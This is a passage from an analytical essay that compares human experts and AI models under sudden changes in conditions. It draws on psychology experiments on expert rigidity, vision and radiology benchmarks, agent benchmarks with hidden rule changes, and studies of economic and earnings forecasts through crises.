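In 1989 the psychologists Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the modified game against a computer. Some changes affected how the game looked, and others altered its deeper structure. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the novices had more trouble with the changes in appearance, while the experts had more trouble adapting to the structural ones. The experts still outplayed the novices under the changed rules, so, as with degradation ratios, a larger decline does not have to mean a worse final performance.

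Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert yet. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether expertise makes people rigid within their own field. It matters less for regime shifts, because a large enough shift also creates a situation in which nobody is an expert yet. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, even doctors who had treated pneumonia for decades had no experience treating it.

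A study of accountants suggests a similar disadvantage of experience. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students in introductory tax courses with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read about a decided tax case and then worked on a new problem. In the first experiment, reading a relevant case helped a little, and experience did not affect how much it helped. In two further experiments, the researchers tried to make the lesson easier to apply by encouraging participants to think about the case in a more useful way and giving them several cases. These changes improved the students' performance but worsened the practitioners'.

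Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, writes that new rules interfered with the experts' reasoning in this study, but Marchant and colleagues blame an old rule. Their extra help appears to have reminded the most experienced practitioners of a rule they had often applied, which interfered with the lesson from the cases. Less experienced practitioners responded to the help as the researchers had expected, but the harm to the experts was a surprise. The explanation for that harm comes from a later analysis of the experts' answers, so it is only suggestive.

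Some other evidence of this kind has not replicated. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass. Bilalić and colleagues note that a more carefully controlled replication found that people with such experience were better at it.

### Cognitive entrenchment and the chess experiments

The management scholar Erik Dane called the general idea cognitive entrenchment. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the mental frameworks that organize what someone knows about a field. With practice, these frameworks become larger, more detailed and more closely connected, but also harder to change. An entrenched expert may therefore keep interpreting a new situation using the old framework.

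Chess provides the best evidence on whether more expertise means more rigidity. Bilalić and colleagues showed players a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a famous sequence that most young players learn, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar but took three. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win.

Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. All six Grandmasters found one, in three moves, as did three of the six International Masters and two of the eleven Masters. None of the eleven Candidate Masters did, although they were much stronger than the average club player. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and every player who had failed now found the three-move win. The familiar solution had kept them from seeing it earlier. Psychologists call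 this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave weaker players the version without the smothered mate. They repeated the comparison with new experts and four other positions, asking for the best move. The table shows the percentage who found the best solution in two groups: experts whose position included the familiar solution, and players about three standard deviations lower in skill whose position did not.

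| Experts | Weaker players | First position: experts, weaker players | Four later positions: experts, weaker players |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (with Grandmasters in the later positions) | Class A | 50%, 63% | 92%, 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18%, 13% | 69%, 66% |
| Candidate Masters | Class C (average) | 0%, 0% | 35%, 47% |

The familiar but inferior solution therefore lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 points on the Elo chess rating scale. In a normal game, an average player has almost no chance against an opponent that much stronger. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions to the first position predicted that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% did.

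The strongest players did not need more time to avoid the trap. Grandmasters found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players have stored even rare patterns so well that they recall them within a few seconds. In the later positions, top players sometimes saw the best move before the familiar one. But the advantage may be smaller than six successes out of six suggest. In the researchers' statistical model, which uses all the players' results, an average Grandmaster has a 64% chance of solving the first position.

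The third experiment is closer to a regime shift. It involved 12 specialists in a chess opening who all knew its standard plan and a detail of the position that makes the plan fail. They solved one position where the plan worked and another where the detail ruled it out. In the last position the detail was still there, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grandmasters realized this, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players thought of the plan but rejected it because of the detail, which no longer ruled it out.

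These results count against a simple version of the entrenchment thesis, in which rigidity keeps growing with expertise. The weaker players who tried the first position with both solutions available all missed the shorter win, so they were not more flexible either. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise.

Dane argues that entrenchment also depends on a person's work and attention, and that experts can avoid it by working in a changing environment or by spending more time on tasks outside their field. This could explain why the most experienced people did best in the chess study and worst in the tax study, since chess players constantly meet new positions, whereas a tax practitioner may apply the same rule for years. But Trinh reported that nobody had tested Dane's two remedies by 2019. Trinh also studied a small sample of healthcare professionals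 and found that, among those who rated themselves as humble, others saw the people with more expertise as more flexible.

The chess puzzles also differ from a regime shift because the rules stayed the same and the familiar solution still won, so the players received no sign that they had missed anything. A perseverative error is more serious, because it means continuing to apply a rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. Card-sorting tests measure this error directly, and researchers have also given them to language models. Experts show signs of it too. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* cites Philip Tetlock's finding that political scientists kept their theories after events had proved their predictions wrong. The paper proposes that a first idea directs a person's attention so that they don't notice alternatives. This fits an eye-tracking study that Trinh describes,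 in which chess players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes stayed on the parts of the board that mattered to the first one.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The people in the urn and chess experiments worked alone. A doctor who is unsure about a strange case can ask a colleague, who may not have fixed on the same first idea. Asking helps less if the colleague has the same training and so tends to make the same mistakes.

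Participants in the urn task also had to infer the switch from the balls alone, while many real changes are announced or reported from places where they have already happened. By the time COVID-19 patients reached many hospitals, for example, doctors there could read about the outbreaks in China and Italy. Without such information, people probably look worse in the experiments than they are. But the experiments make the problem too easy in another way, because participants knew that a switch was possible and how likely it was.

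Most professionals have longer to think than someone watching colored balls appear on a screen, though they may not use the extra time. The chess players in the first experiment could have looked for as long as they liked, but those who failed typically stopped within ten seconds of finding an answer that worked.

Experts at work also have reasons to resist change that laboratory participants don't. Massey and Wu suggest that the owner of a traditional shop may be slower than an online rival to accept that customers are moving to the internet, and that the cost of changing strategy can make people keep the old one too long. News, colleagues and time to think may not be enough to overcome this resistance. Experts who forecast the course of COVID-19 had all three, and many were still overconfident.

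## Tests that give people and AI systems the same change

A laboratory test, unlike a real crisis, can give people and AI systems exactly the same change. Images allow the most control because researchers can set the strength of a distortion and plot accuracy against it. If a system fails abruptly, its accuracy should drop suddenly as the distortion gets stronger.

### Distorted images

In 2018 people were clearly better than neural networks at recognising degraded photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, asked people and three networks to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They degraded the photographs in twelve ways, including noise, blur, rotation and low contrast. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Most of the experiments had only five or six participants, and one had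 three, but together they completed 82,880 trials.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colors changed. People were more accurate with every other distortion, slightly so for low contrast and by a larger margin for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks' accuracy fell rapidly and their answers became concentrated in a few categories. With strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, labeled almost every picture a bottle.

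The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people at it by a large margin, but the training seldom helped with other distortions. Networks that had learned to handle eight kinds of picture got only 11% to 14% right on a kind of noise they had never seen. Guessing would get 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. Two of the distortions, a fine grain and a scatter of black and white dots, look much alike to people. Training on one did not help with the other, so a change that seems trivial to a person can be a large one for a model.

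Newer vision models learn from huge collections of web images, many of them blurred or grainy, so a good score on the old tests may only mean that a model has seen those distortions before. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds a picture out of small photographs, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 university students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and completed 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best students.

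Many of the other models did badly. The size of any lead, whether held by people or a model, depends partly on the design, because the researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or one standard model did no better than chance. Even so, the result contradicts the older finding that people handle distortions better than any network when neither has been prepared for them.

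People still do better than AI systems with some kinds of image. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), people could read distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words, while models that process both images and text failed.

The leading models of late 2026 still make a few elementary mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including a version of Google's Gemini 4, on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four versions that differ in small ways, such as names or layout. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In 86% of families, they answered every version correctly on each of four tries. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would do this in about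 61% of families, so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

Four people answered the original question in each family, and 91% of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people got right and that at least one older model had sometimes got wrong. This selection favored people, but the best models were still more accurate on a single try. People answered each question once and never saw the variants, so the study does not show whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

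### Measuring the size of a distortion

The shape of an accuracy curve depends on the units of distortion. If a researcher doubles the blur at each step, accuracy may seem to collapse between two steps, when smaller steps would show a steady decline. There is also no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that researchers should measure a distortion's severity by its effect on people.

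Their measure uses the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a person's accuracy. The severity of a distortion is

Δ = (average log-odds on distorted images − average log-odds on clear images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the log-odds on clear images. Suppose people get 95% of clear pictures right and 80% of blurred ones. Their log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39, and if s is 0.5, then Δ is about −3.1. Any level of noise that also gives −3.1 is equally severe, however different the pictures look.

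Xu and colleagues applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and level, using existing data from four people for each. In 11 of the combinations, people did not do significantly better than guessing. When they compared people's errors with models' errors, the researchers left out the most extreme group because its images no longer contain enough information to recognize anything.

Models were usually more accurate than people on clear or lightly distorted pictures. However, their accuracy varied more across distortions than people's did, so a model could do very well on one and fail badly on another. People also tended to misclassify the same pictures as one another, while models misclassified different ones. The models were older designs, such as ResNet and CLIP, so accuracy may vary less across distortions in current systems.

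The scale can show whether a model loses more accuracy than people do at the same level of difficulty, but not whether people themselves fail abruptly, because it defines each step by how much people's accuracy falls. Four people per condition is also a small sample for a standard used to judge every model.

### Rare conditions on chest X-rays

Unlike the people in these image experiments, radiologists have special training. People often argue that radiologists will keep an advantage over AI on rare diseases because humans can learn from a few examples. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail* (2024), using 227 radiologists, 324 cases from Stanford's hospital and two AI models. CheXpert, the older kind of model, learned from explicitly labeled X-rays and can assess only 12 conditions. CheXzero learned from 377,110 X-rays and radiologists'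 reports on them, so a user can ask it about any condition by name.

Each radiologist read about 46 cases and estimated the probability of each of 79 conditions. The researchers scored people and models by concordance, a measure related to AUROC that gives the chance of ranking two patients in the same order as a panel of chest radiology specialists did. Guessing scores 0.5. The radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero 0.67. CheXzero also scored higher on the rarest third of the conditions, where the radiologists were only slightly better than guessing.

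CheXpert scored 0.72 on its 12 conditions. But if it gets 0.5 for each of the 67 conditions it cannot assess, its average falls below 0.54, which is worse than the radiologists' average. A model can fail abruptly in the sense that it may beat experts on every condition it has labels for and be useless just outside that range. CheXzero covered every condition but, like the image models, performed unevenly. Its concordance ranged from 0.45, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94, while the radiologists' ranged only from 0.52 to 0.72.

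The panel did not consider 45 of the 79 conditions more likely than not in any case, so the results for rare conditions largely reflect rankings of patients who probably did not have them. Rarity also differs from change, because a rare disease looks much the same from year to year. Radiologists had probably described many of these conditions in the reports that CheXzero learned from, which they could not have done for a disease that did not yet exist.

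### Card sorting

Concept shift is easier to test with language models, because researchers can give them the same written instructions as people and then change a rule. The Wisconsin card sorting task is a standard psychological test of this kind. The player matches a card showing one or more colored shapes to one of four other cards. The correct match depends on color, shape or number, and the player has to work out which from feedback of only "correct" or "incorrect." After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice.

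In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave this task to 120 people, mostly of student age, and five language models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The task had 64 rounds, and the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. The instructions said that the rule could change, but not when or how.

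Four of the models made significantly more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The same four made more perseverative errors, in which a player keeps applying the old rule, than other errors. People and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer perseverative errors than other errors.

The difference in errors may not mean that the four models were rigid and people flexible. Even a perfect player makes one perseverative error at every change, because the first sign of the change is that the old rule fails. The player then has to choose between the two remaining rules and picks the wrong one half the time. If each card matches the item in only one way, perfect play produces about two perseverative errors for every error of another kind. A player who made many random errors would show the human pattern without being any quicker to drop an old rule. Li, Zhang and colleagues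 conclude that the models adapted to new rules faster than people did. A better measure of rigidity would count only the perseverative errors after the first one at each change.

The models also had some advantages. Every prompt listed their previous choices and the results, so they did not need to remember them. The task is well known, so the models may have recognized it from their training data even though the researchers reworded it. All five models are now several generations old, and their replacements are far stronger.

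### Choosing between two options

Other experiments find more signs of rigidity. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and after trial 50 the better option stopped being better. Centaur reduced its use of that option only slightly, with large differences between runs, and in some runs it made the same choice every time. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals.

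Psychologists call this type of task a bandit, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave versions of it to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. In each run, a model searched for gold by choosing between two planets 100 times, and each condition had 200 runs. In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. People in an earlier study split their choices about equally between two such options. With the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures.

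Sticking with one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally good. In another version, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and all three models did close to the best possible with suitable settings. The study shows that the models rarely tried the other planet, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a shift, because the odds never changed during a run.

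The researchers also fitted a simple learning rule to the choices. After each result r, which is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, the player's estimate V of the chosen planet's value changes to V + A(r − V). The learning rate, A, is the fraction of the gap between the result and the estimate that the player corrects. In the version with a better planet, typical estimates of A were between 0.17 and 0.33. If a player values a planet at 0.75 and it stops giving gold, the estimate falls below 0.25 after three failures at the higher rate and six at the lower one. That would not be a very slow response, but a player who has hardly visited the other planet may have no good estimate to compare it with.

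The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. People who use a current model for a decision usually let it reason at length, so these results may not apply to ordinary use. All three developers have since released stronger models.

### A simulated company

A slow response has only mild consequences in card sorting and bandit tasks, but in the EnterpriseArena benchmark, a company that is unprepared for a downturn goes bankrupt. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models manage the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The models worked as agents, choosing actions and seeing the results rather than only answering questions.

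The company starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can look up information and then take one action: close the books to get an accurate picture of the finances, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Economic conditions follow real historical data with the dates disguised, so that a model cannot simply remember when a recession came.

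Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when conditions turned from favorable to adverse. Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived to the end, although the survival rates they give for individual models average about 19%. Most models had five runs.

| Player | Runs that survived |
|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-3-8B | 20% each |
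| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B | 0% |

The professionals raised money early and held more than $150 million at their peak, which carried them through the downturn. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months. The large Qwen model kept making forecasts but never closed the books, and it didn't raise money until its cash was nearly gone. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B built up a reserve of about $100 million and did far better, so a larger model was not necessarily safer.

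The agents' failures developed over years of simulated time, even though they look abrupt. Once conditions worsened, an agent without reserves had few ways to recover, however quickly it noticed the change. The benchmark therefore tests preparation more than adaptation. The professionals may not have predicted this downturn at all, but anyone with long experience in finance knows that good conditions end and that it is easier to raise money before they do.

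Two people are too few to establish how human experts would perform. If each played once, one borrowed about $150 million and the other almost nothing, judging by the average and spread of their borrowing, so the two followed very different strategies. They had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, the same as the two experts who checked the simulator's realism. If they were the same people, they may have known more about the simulator's rules than the models did. The study also tested only one way of setting up the agents, and newer models, such as Gemini 4, have since replaced the strongest ones it tested.

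### Agents whose tools change without notice

Several studies from 2026 test how newer models handle changes partway through ordinary computer work. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. A system called AGNI identifies something that a successful solution depends on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. It then removes that permission without telling the agent. The goal stays the same, and the task is still possible.

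The researchers made 345 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks from three collections and ran seven models five times on each task. The table shows the results for the 140 pairs in one collection. The last column shows the degradation ratio, with error measured by the failure rate.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on changed tasks | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 8.5 |
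| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 6.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 3.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 was the most fragile model by degradation ratio and Mistral-Large-3 the most robust, but GPT-5.5 still completed three times as many of the changed tasks as Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5.4-mini is a clearer case of brittleness. It did better than Kimi-2.6 on ordinary tasks but much worse on changed ones, so anyone who compared the two only on ordinary tasks would have picked the model that handled change worse.

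Agents often noticed that something was wrong but did not work out what to do about it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. When the instructions described the change in advance, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average. This suggests that the models struggled mainly to diagnose the change as they worked, and less to carry out a new plan.

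Training can help, but only if it includes changes. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary practice raised a small model's success on changed tasks from 7% to 11% and on unchanged tasks from 36% to 57%, so the gap grew. The same amount of practice with changed tasks included raised success on new changed tasks to between 28% and 30%, with almost no loss on unchanged ones. Geirhos and colleagues got a weaker result with distorted images, perhaps because Singh's agents practiced on many different changes and could learn to look for them.

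The sizes of these drops depend on how the researchers selected the tasks. They kept only changes that made the original solution fail and that GPT-5.5 could overcome at least once. Changes in real software are often harmless, and some make a task impossible, but the selection excluded both kinds.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a purer case of concept shift on more recent models. An agent has to choose among four actions, such as stronger or weaker responses to a cybersecurity alert, and can run experiments to learn the hidden rule for choosing correctly. At some point the rule changes so that one factor replaces another and a different factor reverses its effect. The only sign of the change is that the agent's decisions start to earn less.

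On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. The other six models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models) scored between 8 and 53. The eight models averaged about 37 when the rule changed and 6 points more when it didn't, so most of their shortfall came from failing to learn the rule in the first place. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained almost 15 points without the change, while GPT-6 Sol gained hardly any.

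The third study of this kind, *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), gave agents several interchangeable sets of tools for scheduling tasks. Only one set worked reliably at a time, and Ye changed which one without notice during sessions of 90 turns. Ye tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with 16 runs each. When the reliable set was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%. The Gemini model often settled into a routine that left out the working tools.

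GPT-5.5 succeeded mostly by calling several sets of tools at once, which is wasteful but sensible when any set might stop working. This strategy lowered its score on Ye's main measure, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the reliable set after each change. An agent that divides its calls equally between the right set and a wrong one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completes every task. Ye then added a sentence telling the agents to keep using whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure. This raised the strongest model, GPT-5.5, from 0.14 to 0.86, but the weaker MiMo-V2.5 only from 0.13 to 0.15.

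None of these three studies compares the agents with people, so a drop from 97% to 75% shows that agents are vulnerable to hidden changes but not that they are more vulnerable than people. An office worker who suddenly cannot save a file also loses time, and may try the same thing again before looking for the cause. The urn experiments suggest that people, too, are far from ideal at noticing such changes. Stronger models than those tested, including Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are now available.

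### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are closer to professional work because people and AI systems answer the same questions about real events before anyone knows the outcomes. Wilson reported a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals' team ahead of the bots' team by 0.26 points per question. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

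These are averages over all the questions, so they could hide a large difference in performance on sudden breaks. Suppose 5 questions in 100 involve a sudden break. A team with an average Brier score of 0.10 on the ordinary questions and 0.60 on the breaks has an overall score of 0.125. A team with scores of 0.11 and 0.41 has the same overall score, although it is much better when conditions change. Neither Wilson's headline result nor the finding of parity on ForecastBench separates the two kinds of question.

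Picking out the questions with surprising answers afterward would not be enough. Suppose one forecaster gives every possible break a 5% chance and another gives every one 30%. If breaks happen 5% of the time, the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the better overall score, 0.05 against 0.11. But on the breaks alone, the second has the better score, 0.49 against 0.90, despite having no idea when a break is coming. The same problem complicates the comparison of weather models on record-breaking days.

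Contest organizers could avoid this problem by marking certain questions before the outcomes are known, such as those that open just after a major policy change or the start of a war. They could then compare how much worse each team does on the marked questions than on similar ones from calmer times. But at five marked questions per hundred, a single contest would have too few to distinguish teams as closely matched as these.

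## Economic crises: analysts, economists and machine learning

Economic crises are a good source of direct comparisons because economists and models have often forecast the same figures through a sudden change in conditions. Human forecasters have often done better than models at the start of a crisis, but their lead has not always lasted, and one study of corporate earnings found that models did better.

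### China's growth before and during the pandemic

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, compared machine-learning forecasts of China's quarterly GDP growth with those of 18 chief economists surveyed by the Yicai Research Institute. The models used about 20 indicators, such as steel output, retail sales and freight traffic. The researchers retrained them every quarter on all the earlier data.

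The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. This gives large misses extra weight. Misses of 1, 1 and 4 points average 2 points, but their root mean squared error is about 2.4. In the table, errors are in percentage points of annual growth, and the last column compares 2020–2022 with 2014–2019.

| Forecaster | 2014–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 | Degradation ratio |
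|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models, average forecast | 0.22 | 2.16 | 3.59 (probably a mistake) | 9.8 |
| Combined models, average forecast | 0.15 | 1.91 | 0.13 | 12.7 |
| Best single model of 2020–2022 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 4.6 |
| Economists, average forecast | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

The combined models condense the indicators into a few common factors and then apply machine learning to those factors. The best single model is one of these combined models and uses kernel ridge regression.

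The error of the average machine-learning forecast became about ten times as large in the pandemic, and that of the economists' forecast three times as large. The economists had the lower ratio even though they started with the smaller error. Their error also grew less in absolute terms, by 0.34 points compared with 1.94 for the models.

The models' average miss in 2020–2022 was 1.81 points, not far below their root mean squared error, so they must have missed by a lot in several quarters, not just one. They still beat a simple autoregression, so the task had become harder for every method. But the survey has no fourth-quarter forecasts after 2014, so the comparison for 2020–2022 covers only nine quarters.

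### What the economists knew about the lockdowns

In the first quarter of 2020, China's GDP was 6.9% lower than a year earlier, after growing 5.8% in the previous quarter. The 6.9% fall was close to the models' lowest forecast.

The economists may have had better information than the models. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and published its first-quarter GDP in mid-April, so anyone who answered the survey in between knew about the lockdown. Yang and colleagues do not say when the economists made their forecasts, but they suggest that the economists used more real-time information than the models did. The study therefore does not fully meet the requirement that both sides have the same information on the same date.

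The models also estimated growth for the current quarter, using indicators from that quarter rather than last year's data. During the pandemic, changes in freight traffic had more influence on some of their forecasts. Their data reflected the lockdown but contained no information about its cause or when it might end.

Knowing the cause was probably also useful a year later. The study measures growth against the same quarter of the previous year. If output falls from 100 to 93.1 and then rises to 110.1, growth in the second year is about 18%, although it averages only about 5% a year over the two years. China reported growth of about 18% for the first quarter of 2021. An economist could predict this rebound with simple arithmetic, but a tree-based model cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data, which included no comparable boom.

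Yang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the models would deserve in the best mixture of the two forecasts. If e is each side's error, they looked for the weight w that best fits

e(economists) = w × [e(economists) − e(models)] + remaining error

A weight of 0 means that the models add nothing to the economists' forecast, and a weight of 1 means the reverse. The estimates ranged from about −0.08 to 0.16, and most were very close to zero. But this calculation covers 2014–2023 and gives the most influence to quarters with large errors, so it mainly reflects the pandemic. In 2014–2019 the combined models were slightly more accurate than the economists.

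### The 2008 crisis and the recovery in 2023

The same kinds of model did much better in the global financial crisis. The median machine-learning forecast had an error of 0.36 in 2008–2010, compared with 0.58 in the other years from 2005 to 2015. Over all of 2005–2015, the average machine-learning forecast had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the average forecast of a different expert panel, run from Peking University. Yang and colleagues do not give the panel's error for the crisis years alone, so these figures do not show whether the models beat the experts during the crisis.

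They attribute the difference between the two crises to what caused each one. The financial crisis reduced foreign demand for Chinese exports, whereas the lockdowns shut down activity directly, an effect the models could not have learned from earlier data. The pandemic also pushed growth far outside its previous range.

The best method in one crisis could be among the worst in the other. In 2020–2022 the kernel model had an error of 0.92, while the other models' errors ranged from 1.68 to 4.28. In 2008–2010 its error was 1.61, higher than the simple autoregression's 1.43. Someone choosing a model by its record in the financial crisis would have had no reason to choose the kernel model for the pandemic. Even choosing it with hindsight would have given an error nearly twice the economists'.

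Forecasters can choose between models without hindsight by giving more weight to those that have recently done well. When the researchers weighted models by their accuracy over the previous four quarters, the error in 2020–2022 was 1.42, compared with 1.81 for an equal average of all the models. That was still nearly three times the economists' error.

Some models recovered well after a large failure. In 2023 the combined models had an error of only 0.13, while the economists were no more accurate than in the pandemic years. The comparison covers just three quarters, so it is weak evidence that the models had overtaken the economists.

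The study also gives an error of 3.59 for the average of the pure machine-learning models in 2023, which would mean they kept getting worse. That figure is probably a mistake. No individual model had an error above 2.82 that year, and the average of several forecasts cannot have a larger root mean squared error than the worst of them. The error the study reports for the whole decade, 1.17, is also too low to include such a bad year.

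### Analysts' earnings forecasts in 47 countries

In *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, the finance researcher Yuhan Ye (2025) examined more than 200 economic shocks in 47 countries. Some shocks were global, such as the 2008 crisis, and others were national, such as Argentina's default in 2001. Ye compared stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings with those of models trained on company accounts, market data and economic indicators. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2025.

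Ye's method depends on separating three influences on an analyst's errors. Soft information is knowledge the analyst has that isn't in the model's data, such as a manager's tone on a site visit. Bias is a predictable tendency, such as being too optimistic. Noise is variation with no pattern, as when two analysts with the same facts reach different numbers.

To estimate these, Ye removes the part of each forecast, and of actual earnings, that public data can predict. If analysts' remaining judgments tend to match what actually happens, they must know something that the model does not. Let Θ be the variance of the soft information, α the strength of analysts' response to it, and Σ the variance of their noise. With a correct response, α is 1. Three quantities in the data then identify all three values:

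- The covariance between the remaining earnings and an analyst's remaining forecast is αΘ.
- The variance of an analyst's remaining forecast is α²Θ + Σ.
- The covariance between two analysts' remaining forecasts for the same company is α²Θ.

Suppose these are 8, 10 and 4. Dividing the third by the first gives α = 0.5, so analysts respond to soft information half as strongly as they should. Then Θ is 16 and Σ is 6.

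In this example, the model misses the soft information, which gives it a squared error of 16. The analyst underuses that information, which gives an error of (1 − α)²Θ, or 4, but noise and bias add to the analyst's error. The table adds invented figures for bias and for a later stage of the crisis, and it leaves out surprises that neither the model nor the analyst could have predicted.

| Source of squared error | Analyst at the start | Analyst later | Model |
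|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or underused soft information | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Noise | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Bias | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 16 |

Ye reports that in real crises, analysts were more accurate than models at the onset, especially in forecasts less than a year ahead, when they could take account of a new policy or a broken supply chain before it showed up in company data. Analysts knew just as much later in the crisis, but they revised their forecasts too often or too strongly, and bias and noise grew. The models adjusted as new data arrived and eventually matched or overtook the analysts in accuracy. This tended to happen quickly in countries with good public data, but elsewhere it took longer or remained incomplete.

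According to Ye, analysts beat the models at first in 2020, when they expected the pandemic to end soon, but lost their lead when they later became pessimistic. Their early lead may be weaker evidence for the value of soft information than it seems. Analysts are often too optimistic in normal times, and a quick recovery in profits would have made their optimistic forecasts more accurate even if they had no special knowledge.

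The method has other weaknesses as a test of how people and models handle change. It assumes that the model makes the best possible use of public data. When conditions change, the relations the model learned may no longer hold, and an analyst can beat it just by reading a government announcement. Ye's calculation would attribute that success to soft information, although the announcement was public. The method also assumes that analysts' noise is independent, so if they copy one another's mistakes, the calculation overstates their response to soft information. Ye acknowledges that the calculation also holds the amount of soft information constant over time, although it may well change during a crisis.

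The draft presents most of its crisis results in charts, with few exact figures, so it is hard to judge the size of the analysts' early lead. It is also inconsistent about the direction of some biases. In one passage, analysts in countries with good public data are too optimistic, but in the description of a chart for Germany, the main example of such a country, their forecasts are too low.

### A closer match between analysts and models

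Ye's second draft, *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025), dates from November and matches analysts' forecasts with models' forecasts more carefully than the first. Whenever an analyst forecasts a company's annual earnings, a model trained for that country forecasts the same figure on the same day, using only information available by then. Ye retrains each model once a year on the previous five years of data. The comparison includes only forecasts made within a year of the earnings announcement.

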